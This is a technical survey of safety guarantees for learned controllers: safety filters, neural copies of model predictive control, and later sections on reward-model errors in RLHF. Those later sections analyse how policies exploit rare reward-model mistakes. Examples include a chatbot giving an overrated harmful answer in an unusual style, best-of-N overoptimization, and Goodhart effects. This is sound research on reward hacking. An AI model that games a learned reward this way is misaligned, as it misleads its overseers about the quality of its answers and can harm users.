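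Wabersich and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for the exact version of their filter than for the learned one. They start from a convex set in which the system can always remain, and define $h$ by how much the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state. They prove that the system never leaves the set under the exact version, which covers linear systems, but claim only that it approaches a neighbourhood of the set under the learned version, with the size of that neighbourhood depending on the network's error.

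The learned version isn't always much faster. In a steering simulation, it took 5.47 milliseconds per step, compared with 5.95 for the exact version. For the motor, which has only two state variables, the researchers solved the exact problem in advance for all possible inputs. The solution consists of 127 linear pieces, and finding and evaluating the right one takes at most 28 microseconds.

Learning saves more time for filters that plan many steps ahead. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes these *predictive safety filters*, which search for a plan that ends in a set already known to be safe. In *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, Didier and Zeilinger (2024) train a network to estimate how badly the best plan from each state would violate the constraints. The violation is zero in the safe set and positive outside it. At an unsafe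 state, the filter requires the estimated violation to fall by a fixed fraction $c$ of its largest possible decrease, so the filter's optimization problem always has a solution.

If the network is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the true violation measure falls at each step by at least $c$ times the largest possible decrease, minus $4\varepsilon$. Two of the four errors come from evaluating the network before and after the step, and two from estimating the largest decrease. Near the safe set, the possible decrease becomes so small that the $4\varepsilon$ can cancel it. Didier and Zeilinger therefore prove that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, the system reaches a neighbourhood of the safe set and stays there, but not that it reaches the safe set itself.

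In a simulation of a miniature race car among nine obstacles, the original method took 500 milliseconds per step. The learned filter took 0.26 milliseconds when it accepted the proposed action and 37 milliseconds when it had to change the action. The car's control step is 20 milliseconds, so the learned filter was still too slow for real time when it had to intervene.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, use tightening to recover a full guarantee. They learn a function $Q(x,u)$ of both the state and the action, where $Q\le0$ means that the action keeps the system in the safe set. Because $Q$ judges actions directly, they can choose a network whose output is quadratic in the action, which makes the filter's problem easy to solve even for nonlinear machines. If the learned $Q$ is off by at most $\Delta$, there are three cases:

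- Without tightening, the system can violate its constraints by up to $\Delta$, provided that the filter's problem always has a solution.
- If the designers tighten the constraints by at least $\Delta$ before learning $Q$, there is no violation, with the same proviso.
- If every safe state has an action with a true $Q$ of $-\lambda$ or less, and $\lambda$ is at least $2\Delta$, there is no violation and the problem always has a solution.

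In the third case, the filter accepts an action if its learned value is at most $-\lambda+\Delta$. With $\lambda=0.05$ and $\Delta=0.02$, this threshold is $-0.03$. Some action has a true value of at most $-0.05$, so its learned value is at most $-0.03$ and it passes. Any action that passes has a true value of at most $-0.01$, so it is safe. $\lambda$ therefore has to cover $\Delta$ twice, once so that a safe action passes and again so that no unsafe action does. This makes the safe set smaller, and the quadratic form shrinks it further because a less flexible network has a larger $\Delta$.

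He and colleagues tested these filters on a simulated pendulum, starting from 551 states near the edge of the safe set. Several violations occurred without tightening, while the third method kept almost all trajectories safe. That method did worse when they replaced the quadratic form with a general neural network, and they attribute this mainly to suboptimal answers from the solver. But by their theorem, a suboptimal action that passes the filter's test is still safe, so either the solver returned actions that failed the test, or the network's error was larger than $\lambda/2$.

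## Can a neural network imitate an exact controller and keep its guarantee?

Engineers can start from a controller that already has a safety proof and train a neural network to copy it, instead of filtering the actions of a policy that may be unsafe. The copy runs much faster, but it is never exact, and the proof covers only the original controller.

The original is usually *model predictive control* (MPC). At every step, the controller measures the state and uses a model $f$ of the machine to plan the next $N$ actions. It solves

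$$\text{minimize } \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V_f(x_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\; x_k\in\mathcal X,\; u_k\in\mathcal U,\; x_N\in\mathcal X_f.$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of each step, such as the distance from a target, and $V_f$ is the cost of the final state. The sets $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ contain the allowed states and actions. The *terminal set* $\mathcal X_f$ is a region around the target in which a simple fixed rule is known to keep the machine safe. The controller applies only the first action of the plan, then measures the state and plans again.

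The safety proof starts with a ten-step plan that satisfies the constraints. After the first action, the remaining nine steps still satisfy them and end in the terminal set. The fixed rule supplies a tenth step, so a feasible plan also exists at the next state. As with a safety filter, the plan must be feasible but need not be optimal. The machine is sure to reach its target if each new plan has an objective value no higher than that of the old plan's remaining steps.

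Computing the plan can take too long. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) simulated a chemical reactor that needs a new action every 0.1 seconds. Their solver took 0.71 seconds on average to compute one, while a network trained on the solver's answers took 3 milliseconds. But the network outputs only the next action, not a plan, so the proof no longer applies.

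### Treating the network's error as a disturbance

Hertneck and colleagues recover the guarantee in two parts. They design the controller to tolerate any error of up to $\eta$ in its action, and then check that the network's action stays within $\eta$ of the controller's. If it does, the machine receives

$$u=\pi_{\text{MPC}}(x)+d,\qquad |d|\le\eta,$$

which is a disturbance the controller can handle.

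The tolerance comes from constraint tightening, which has to increase along the plan because each error also affects later states. A feedback rule limits this effect by pulling nearby trajectories together, so that each step multiplies the distance between them by at most $r<1$. If a single error can use up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the room within the constraints, the plan must keep free a fraction

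$$\varepsilon\,(1+r+\dots+r^{k-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}$$

of that room at step $k$. For the reactor, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0022 and $r$ is about 0.9956. The constraints therefore tighten by 0.22% one step ahead and by about 27% at the end of the 180-step plan. The factor $1/(1-r)$, about 230, acts as a condition number. There are now fewer states from which a feasible plan exists, so the region with a guarantee is smaller.

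This method allows an error of only $\eta=0.0051$ in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2, but a network can achieve that. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an earlier method would have allowed at most $10^{-41}$, far smaller than the rounding error of double precision.

### Checking the network on random trajectories

They don't prove that the network stays within $\eta$ at every state. Instead, they simulate the network from random starting states. A trajectory passes if the network's action is within $\eta$ of the controller's at every state until the reactor reaches the terminal set. Let $\mu$ be the true share of trajectories that pass, and $\hat\mu$ the share among $p$ independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

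$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge a\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2pa^2}.$$

For an accuracy of $a=0.01$ and a confidence of 99%, the right side must be 0.01, so

$$p=\frac{\ln 200}{2\times0.01^2}\approx26{,}500.$$

About 26,500 trajectories are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. Estimating it to within 0.001 would take a hundred times as many, and the slow solver has to run at every state on every trajectory for comparison.

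In the test, 99.87% of 34,980 trajectories passed. With that many samples, $a$ is 0.0087, so Hertneck and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99% of trajectories pass. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when failures are this rare. An exact binomial calculation on the same data would put the failure rate below about 0.2%. If no trajectory fails, 459 trajectories are enough to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

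The procedure also has a small flaw. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of trajectories is fixed in advance, but the procedure adds trajectories until the check passes, which gives a bad network several chances to pass by luck. This probably matters little here because the data support a much stronger conclusion than the one drawn.

More seriously, the guarantee covers only a share of the starting states. If one start in 10,000 leads to a failure, 26,500 trajectories will include only two or three such starts, and the network will pass. A reactor that starts a million times would then fail about a hundred times.

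The guarantee also depends on how the researchers chose the starting states, which they drew uniformly from the region where the controller has a plan. Suppose that all the failures come from one corner that makes up 1% of this region. If a factory starts half of its runs in that corner, half of its runs may fail, and the test result is still correct. (A trajectory that fails the test doesn't necessarily cause an accident, since an error above $\eta$ may do no harm.)

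In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a real robot arm. They divided the total tolerance between the network's error and the model's mismatch with the arm. The network learned from about 50 million solved problems and ran in about 1 millisecond, about 200 times faster than the solver.

However, the network met its error limit at only about 90% of the sampled points, and a trajectory passes only if every point on it does. If points failed independently, only about 35% of ten-step trajectories would pass. Nubert and colleagues saw no failures in their reported experiments, but they acknowledge that the 90% rate doesn't give a high-probability guarantee for whole trajectories. The arm's controller depends on 11 numbers and the reactor's on two, which suggests that a uniform error limit gets much harder to meet as systems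 grow.

### Checking every plan before using it

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, avoid the need for an error limit by training the network to output the whole plan. A computer can check a plan by simulating it, which is much easier than finding one. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. The network proposes a plan for the current state.
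2. The computer simulates the plan and checks that it satisfies all the constraints and ends in the terminal set.
3. If the plan is feasible and costs less than the stored one, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The machine applies the first action. The computer stores the remaining actions and adds one from the fixed rule.

The original safety proof applies again because the machine always follows a feasible plan. It applies even if the network is untrained, although the machine would then mostly follow its stored plan. The proof assumes that the model is exact and that a feasible plan is available at the start.

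Hose and colleagues tested the algorithm on a version of the same reactor and on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables that flies near a wall:

| | Reactor | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the stored plan | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Time per step, with the check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Time per step, exact solver | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |

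The comparison somewhat favors the network, because the solver started from scratch each time instead of from its previous answer. In one run, the quadrotor flew into the wall when it used the network alone, even though the network's plans had been feasible for the first 0.6 seconds. With the check, it used the stored plan for three steps and avoided the wall.

The reactor used its stored plan almost half the time, but hardly ever for safety reasons. In 99.9% of these cases, the network's plan had a higher cost than the stored one. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* that both costs approach zero near the target, so the algorithm rejects good plans over tiny numerical differences. They therefore accept a plan with a slightly higher cost, as long as the excess is at most a fixed fraction $c<1$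 of the previous step's cost $\ell$. The current plan's cost still falls by at least $(1-c)\,\ell$ per step, so the machine converges to its target.

With this change, four simulated machines used 97.2% to 99.1% of the network's plans, with an average objective value within 0.3% of the exact controller's. Clement and colleagues also trained the network on the model itself instead of on the solver's answers. Training took at most 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 37 hours for Hose's quadrotor. The guarantee depends on properties of the terminal set, but for two of the machines they tested these properties on many sampled states instead of proving them.

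The algorithm needs a feasible plan to start, which is easy to find for a machine at rest. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) point out in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that finding one may otherwise require the slow solver. They repair infeasible plans by solving a short series of easier optimization problems. For a pair of connected water tanks, this raised the share of feasible plans from 38.56% to 99.92% on the same states used to train the network. The network and the repair together took 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 140 for the exact solver.

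Wang and colleagues also prove what a suboptimal plan costs in stability. Let $V$ be the cost of the best plan from the current state. In the simplest case, where every plan is feasible and costs at most $\beta$ more than the best one,

$$V_{\text{next}}\le\rho V+\beta,$$

for some $\rho$ below 1 that depends on the system. $V$ therefore eventually falls to about $\beta/(1-\rho)$ or less, and the tanks settle near their target levels but perhaps not exactly at them. The theorem needs the bound $\beta$ at every state in the region. Their sampling method shows with 99% confidence that a computed bound holds for at least 95% of the states in each small part of the region. They say plainly that this doesn't establish stability, because the tanks may pass through one of the other states.

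### When the controller has several best answers

Training a network to match the controller's actions can fail even with unlimited data. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the next state is $x^2-u^2$ and the goal is to reach zero. At $x=1$, the actions $u=1$ and $u=-1$ are equally good. If the solver returns each of them half the time, a network trained to minimize the squared difference learns their average, $u=0$, and the system stays at 1. Similarly, a robot that could pass an obstacle on the left or the right may learn to drive straight into it.

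Their solution is to score an action by its consequences:

$$L(x,u)=\ell(x,u)+\hat V\big(f(x,u)\big),$$

where $\hat V$ is a second network that estimates the cost of the best plan from the next state. Both good actions now score well and their average scores badly, so the trained network settles on one of the two.

Milios and colleagues prove that the system remains stable even if training only approximately minimizes this loss. The system ends up in a neighbourhood of its target, and the neighbourhood shrinks to the target as two errors go to zero: the error of $\hat V$ and the amount by which the policy's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. But the theorem requires a bound on both errors at every state, and it assumes that the network never takes the system to a state where the controller has no plan.

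The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that has to get around a circular obstacle. They ran each policy 500 times for 100 steps and counted the states inside the obstacle:

- a network trained to match the controller's actions had 861;
- a network trained on the new loss had 108;
- a policy that searched for the action with the lowest loss at every step had 185, though these violations were less severe.

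Some of the starting states made a violation unavoidable. Both networks took about 4 microseconds per action, and the search took 2.5 milliseconds.

The new loss is clearly better in practice, but the theorem guarantees little for this robot. On the training data, the largest error of $\hat V$ was about 94, or 70% in relative terms, and the largest excess loss was 144. Milios and colleagues say that a guarantee for the constraints is also possible if the bound on the excess loss is no larger than the bound on the error of $\hat V$, but here it was larger.

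More training can't remove the error entirely, because the network's output varies continuously with the state. Between the states where it steers left and those where it steers right, there must be some where it steers straight ahead. The proof that the policy approaches an optimal one as the amount of data grows excludes such cases by assuming that a continuous optimal policy exists.

### Bounding the error between training points

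*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) returns to the two-part method but replaces the random test with a bound that holds for every state. Interval and linear bounds alone can't provide one, because the exact controller is a solver rather than a formula. The paper instead bounds how fast the outputs of the controller and the network can change with the state.

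Suppose the nearest training point is a distance $D$ away, and the network's error there is at most $e$. Between the two points, the controller's action changes by at most $L_{\text{MPC}}D$ and the network's by at most $L_{\text{NN}}D$. The error at the new state is therefore at most

$$e+(L_{\text{MPC}}+L_{\text{NN}})\,D.$$

They tested this on a simulated reactor with four concentrations as its state. The controller tolerates an error of 0.05, which is 10% of the range of its action. With $e=0.01$, $L_{\text{MPC}}=3.15$ and $L_{\text{NN}}=3.5$, every state must be within

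$$D=\frac{0.05-0.01}{3.15+3.5}\approx0.006$$

of a training point. This took 6,417,883 points, and the exact controller had to compute an action for each one. The finished network took 0.59 milliseconds per action, compared with 20.73 for the solver. In 16,000 evaluations along 100 trajectories, its largest error was 0.00086, almost sixty times smaller than the limit, and neither controller violated a constraint.

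The bound is deterministic in form, but it depends on an estimated constant. Alsmeier and colleagues enforce $L_{\text{NN}}$ during training, so that value is reliable. But they estimate $L_{\text{MPC}}$ by measuring the controller's slope at 10,000 points, and the slope may be steeper elsewhere. They also estimate the region to cover from a grid. The theorem requires the nearby training point to lie in the same region of smooth behaviour as the new state. If the controller's action jumps between them, as it can near an obstacle, the theorem gives no bound on the error.

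The number of points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At the same spacing, each additional concentration would multiply that number by more than 60, so the method is infeasible for the ten-variable quadrotor.

Tolerating errors can also tighten the limits a controller must plan within. In a second example, a drone moves up and down, and its controller tolerates a thrust error of 3 newtons in a 60-newton range. The planning method assumes that each step can magnify earlier errors by 5% and that no feedback corrects them. By the end of a 30-step plan, the allowed range of heights is 31% smaller and the allowed range of speeds is 37% smaller.

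### What each guarantee costs

The times below come from different computers and systems, so they show only rough magnitudes.

| Method | Time per action | Work in advance | Price of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues | 3 ms | about 500 hours | smaller safe region, and up to 1% of starts may fail |
| Hose and colleagues | 0.08–0.21 ms | 4,100 processor-hours of data generation for the quadrotor | a check at every step, an exact model and a feasible first plan |
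| Milios and colleagues | 0.004 ms | 3,262 solved problems | errors with no proven bound |
| Alsmeier and colleagues | 0.59 ms | 6.4 million solved problems | smaller safe region, and an estimated slope |

When the model is accurate and there is time to simulate one plan per step, Hose's check is the best choice. It takes a fraction of a millisecond, and the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the network learned. But it is vulnerable to outside disturbances. If a gust pushes a drone a few centimetres toward a wall, the stored plan starts from the wrong place and may no longer be feasible, and the network's new plan may fail the check as well. A controller designed with a tolerance can allow for the gust in advance, as Nubert and colleagues did for the mismatch between their model and the real arm. Hose and colleagues also build a tolerance into the controller that their network copies,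 but they use it so that more of the network's plans pass the check, and leave model errors to future work.

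## Does a small error in a learned objective mean a small loss?

The controllers in the last section minimize a cost function that an engineer wrote down. Nobody can write down an exact objective for a task like answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, so developers learn one from human judgments. They train a *reward model* to predict how good people would find each answer or action, then train a policy to score highly on it.

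The policy that maximizes a learned reward model is close to the best possible if the model's error is small for every policy, but it can be close to the worst possible if the error is small only on average over the training data.

### When the error is small for every policy

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value under the learned objective. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy. If $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$ and $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$, then

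$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$. The loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. If training stops at a policy that scores $\delta$ below the maximum of $\hat J$, the middle step weakens by $\delta$ and the bound becomes $2\varepsilon+\delta$.

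The factor of 2 allows for errors in opposite directions, like those of the agent that should wait. Errors that are the same for both policies cancel when the policies are compared. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) evaluates policies with a learned model of their surroundings and finds that the error in the estimated difference between two policies is often smaller than the sum of their separate errors.

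*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation in training. It fits the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so any error that depends only on the prompt cancels. For linear models this isn't always an improvement, because fitting differences can make the estimates noisier.

### One wrong score in ten thousand

Suppose a chatbot's ordinary answers are all worth 9, and the reward model scores them correctly. One rare answer is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 10. This answer makes up 0.0001 of the training data, so the average error is

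$$0.0001\times10=0.001.$$

Although that looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 10, an exact maximizer loses 9 because it always gives the rare answer, which has the highest score. If the ordinary answers were worth 9.99, it would lose 9.99. The $2\varepsilon$ bound still holds, but $\varepsilon$ is the largest error, which is 10.

A weaker search is less likely to find the mistake. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model generates $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 0.01% chance of being the bad one, the bad one appears among 10 answers 0.1% of the time and among 10,000 answers 63% of the time.

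*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment with this pattern. When a learned verifier chose among answers, the true reward peaked near $N=512$ and fell to 0.10 at $N=2{,}048$, even though the verifier's scores went up. When the system chose by executing the answers, the true reward rose steadily to 0.83.

Choosing among more candidates can raise or lower the loss. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, choosing among 32 policies instead of 8 raised the loss from 0.047 to 0.083 on a simulated walking task, but lowered it from 0.0011 to 0.0001 on a running task.

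A positive correlation between reward and quality isn't enough either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs:

| Output | Share of data | True acceptability | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly, so reward and acceptability mostly rise together. Before optimization, average acceptability is 0.74. A policy that maximizes the learned reward always picks the third output, so average acceptability falls to 0.4.

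### When a low average error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this problem *error-regret mismatch* in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy's *regret* on a scale from 0 (the best policy) to 1 (the worst), and a reward model's error as a fraction of the range of the true rewards. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the training data in which action $a$ occurs in state $s$. They call $D$ *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on $D$ leads only to policies with regret below a chosen limit $L$.

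Their positive result is that if every state-action pair has some positive share of the data, $D$ is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$. It is sufficient that

$$\varepsilon\;<\;\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(R)}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $\text{range}(J)$ is the difference in value between the best and worst policies, and $\text{range}(R)$ is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. An error of size $e$ on a pair with share $p$ adds $pe$ to the average, so no single error can exceed $\varepsilon$ divided by the smallest share. A tiny average error therefore forces the worst-case error to be small.

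For a single choice, the first two factors reduce to $1/\sqrt2$. If the rarest answer has a share of 0.0001 and $L$ is 0.1, the average error must be below 0.000007. Dividing the chatbot's reward model error of 0.001 by the true range of 9 gives 0.00011, about sixteen times this limit.

Fluri and colleagues show that their limit is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible, so a better proof could improve it only slightly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about $10^{-47}$. For the guarantee to apply, the average error would have to be even smaller, far below the rounding error of any common number format.

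The negative result is that, for fixed $\varepsilon$ and $L$, a data distribution $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. Suppose a reward model is correct everywhere except on those pairs, where it gives the highest possible reward. Its error is at most the full reward range and occurs on less than $\varepsilon$ of the data, so its average error is below $\varepsilon$ times that range. Under this model, the high-regret policy earns the highest possible reward at every step, so it is optimal.

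Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data may contain many harmful answers with low ratings, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model can overrate answers in that style with almost no effect on its average error.

Adding examples of one style doesn't solve the problem if there are many others. Suppose there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies, and no two of them visit the same pair. Their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one policy has a share of $\varepsilon$ or less, and every data distribution is unsafe. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, a hundred styles of harmful answer are enough to make this happen.

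For policies that simply maximize the learned reward, Fluri and colleagues also give a list of linear inequalities that tests exactly whether $D$ is safe. Writing the list requires knowing the true rewards, so the test is useful only for small examples.

These theorems show that a bad reward model with a low average error exists, but not that training will produce it. Fluri says that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody yet knows how many real failures such models cause. A guarantee based only on average error still has to account for such a model.

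### What a penalty for leaving the reference policy repairs

Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. The standard penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

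$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\hat R$ is the learned reward. In the chatbot example, the bad answer's score is 1 point above the others. If the reference policy gives that answer with probability 0.0001, the new policy gives it 1.5% of the time at $\lambda=0.2$ and 69% of the time at $\lambda=0.1$. A strong penalty therefore repairs this error, although it also limits useful changes.

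But an equally strong penalty can fail against a rarer answer. For the policy to give an answer about half the time, the answer's score must exceed the others' by $\lambda\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is its probability under the reference policy. At $\lambda=1$, the required lead is 9.2 points for $p=10^{-4}$ and 18.4 points for $p=10^{-8}$. Because the answer is truly 9 points worse than the others, the reward model must overrate it by 18.2 points in the first case and 27.4 in the second. These errors add 0.0018 and 0.00000027 to the average error. A rarer answer therefore requires a somewhat larger error, but that error adds much less to the average.

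Fluri and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of penalties at any fixed penalty strength, the data distribution is unsafe if the state-action pairs that some worst policy visits are rare enough in the data. In their version for language models, training is unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. This condition is probably common, since a language model gives almost all possible answers a negligible probability.

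There is also a positive result for penalties, though it is weaker than a guarantee of low regret. The trained policy is better than the reference policy if the data cover every pair, the average error is small enough, and the reference policy leaves room for improvement even after the penalty.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome also depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If errors above $x$ have a probability of $e^{-x}$, restricting the original model to answers with errors above 1,000 produces a KL divergence of 1,000. If the probability is $1/x^2$, the divergence is only $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)\approx13.8$. When errors are *heavy-tailed*, as in the second case, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the original model. When errors are light-tailed, as in the first, loosening the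 penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be.

The penalty may add little even in ordinary cases. In experiments with language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the penalty raised the learned score at a given distance from the original model but didn't measurably raise the true score. The paper notes that this could depend on the training settings.

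### Coverage as a condition number

The rarest pair in the data matters only if the policy visits it. We can therefore compare how often the policy visits each pair with how often the pair appears in the data. If $C$ is the largest ratio between the two, then

$$\text{average error where the policy goes}\;\le\;C\times\text{average error on the data}.$$

This has the same form as the rule for condition numbers, and $C$ is the factor by which optimization can magnify the error. A policy that gives each answer as often as it appears in the data has $C=1$. The chatbot's policy always gives the same answer, which makes up 0.0001 of the data, so $C$ is 10,000. Multiplying this by the average error of 0.001 gives 10, which is exactly the reward model's error on that answer.

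Reward models are often trained on squared errors, for which the factor is roughly $\sqrt C$. Lee and colleagues prove that a policy maximizing the learned reward loses at most $2\sqrt{C-1}$ times the root-mean-square error. In the example, that error is 0.1 and the bound is about 20, roughly twice the actual loss. Their lower bound also grows with $\sqrt C$, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on coverage.

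$C$ depends on the policy, which nobody knows until training ends, so a guarantee made in advance needs the data to cover every policy that training might choose. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of learning from recorded data, Jiang and Xie (2025) call this *all-policy coverage* and contrast it with *single-policy coverage*, which requires the data to cover only one good policy.

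Single-policy coverage can be enough if the learner is *pessimistic*, which means that it maximizes a lower bound on each policy's value. If $J_{\text{low}}(\pi)\le J(\pi)$ for every policy and $\hat\pi$ maximizes $J_{\text{low}}$, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)-J_{\text{low}}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)-J_{\text{low}}(\pi^*).$$

The loss is at most the uncertainty about the best policy's value, even if the learner's estimates for other policies are poor. In the example, there is too little data on the rare answer to give it a high lower bound, so the policy gives an ordinary answer. But the lower bounds must be valid for every policy, which is hard to prove for a neural network.

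When coverage is good, pessimism may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, under a standard model of human preferences, acting on the plain estimates needs about as much data as a pessimistic method but much less computation.

Coverage can worsen quickly over a sequence of decisions. One way to evaluate a new policy from an old policy's records is to reweight each sequence by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one. If the new policy is up to twice as likely to take each action, the weight after 50 steps can reach $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$. Jiang and Xie explain that methods that estimate the value of individual states can avoid this growth, as long as the data cover the states and actions that the new policy visits.

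Developers can also collect more data, but they first need to know where to collect it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because good data must already cover the policies that would exploit the model's errors. For learned simulators, it proposes training a separate policy to seek out large errors, then collecting data where that policy goes.

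### Stopping before the true reward falls

Another way to limit the loss from an error in the learned reward is to optimize less. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop optimizing in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the learned reward as a *proxy* for the true one, and describe each policy by a vector $\eta$ that lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's value is then the dot product of $\eta$ with a vector of rewards.

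The possible vectors form a shape with flat faces. Optimization moves $\eta$ in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until $\eta$ reaches a face, where it must turn and follow that face. Each turn increases the angle between $\eta$'s path and the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly.

Suppose the angle between the true and proxy reward vectors is at most $\theta$. If a step makes an angle $\phi$ with the proxy, it makes an angle of at most $\phi+\theta$ with the true reward. As long as $\phi+\theta$ is no more than 90°, the step can't lower the true value. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

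$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}\;<\;\sin\theta\;\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|.$$

The vector $R_{\text{proxy}}$ excludes any part of the reward that is the same for every policy. At $\theta=20°$, optimization stops when the proxy rises at less than 34% of its fastest possible rate. Stopping here protects the true reward, unlike stopping value iteration early, which makes its answer worse.

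Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, optimizing the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Early stopping prevented every such drop, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as further optimization could lower any reward within the angle.

The method requires an upper bound on the angle $\theta$ in advance. If the bound is too large, optimization stops too early and the policy loses reward. If it is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments.

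But a low average error doesn't imply a small angle. In the chatbot example, the angle is 180°, because the true reward puts the rare answer below all the others and the proxy puts it above them. The angle gives every answer the same weight, however rare it is in the data. A commenter on a LessWrong post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar objection. When the British paid for dead snakes, people began to farm them, and the number of dead snakes no longer even approximately measured what the British wanted.

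*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows more generally that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities and a suitable proxy can still improve on the present situation.

### Two bounds on safety costs

Some methods learn a safety cost separately from the reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, train a policy on recorded data, first to reduce the cost and then to increase the reward. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\varrho$, the expected total cost after the first stage is at most

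$$\kappa+O\!\left(\frac{c_{\max}\sqrt C\,\sqrt{d\,\ell\log d+\log(1/\varrho)}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt N}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the permitted cost, $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, and the network has $d$ parameters in $\ell$ layers. The $O$ hides an unknown constant, so the formula doesn't give a numerical limit for a real system, but it shows how the possible excess grows. If $C$ is four times as large, the possible excess doubles, and offsetting that takes four times as much data. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the possible excess by 100, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times as much data.

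The proof has a gap. It bounds the largest error over all pairs by $\sqrt C$ times the root-mean-square error on the data, but coverage limits only the average error on the pairs the policy produces. If the chatbot's policy produced the same distribution of pairs as the data, $C$ would be 1 and the root-mean-square error 0.1, but the largest error would still be 10. The theorem may be repairable, because bounding the expected cost requires only averages.

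Yang and colleagues limit the new policy's KL divergence from the policy that collected the data, but this doesn't keep $C$ small either. If the earlier policy took an action once in a million times and the new policy takes it 1% of the time, $C$ is at least 10,000, while the KL divergence can be as low as 0.08.

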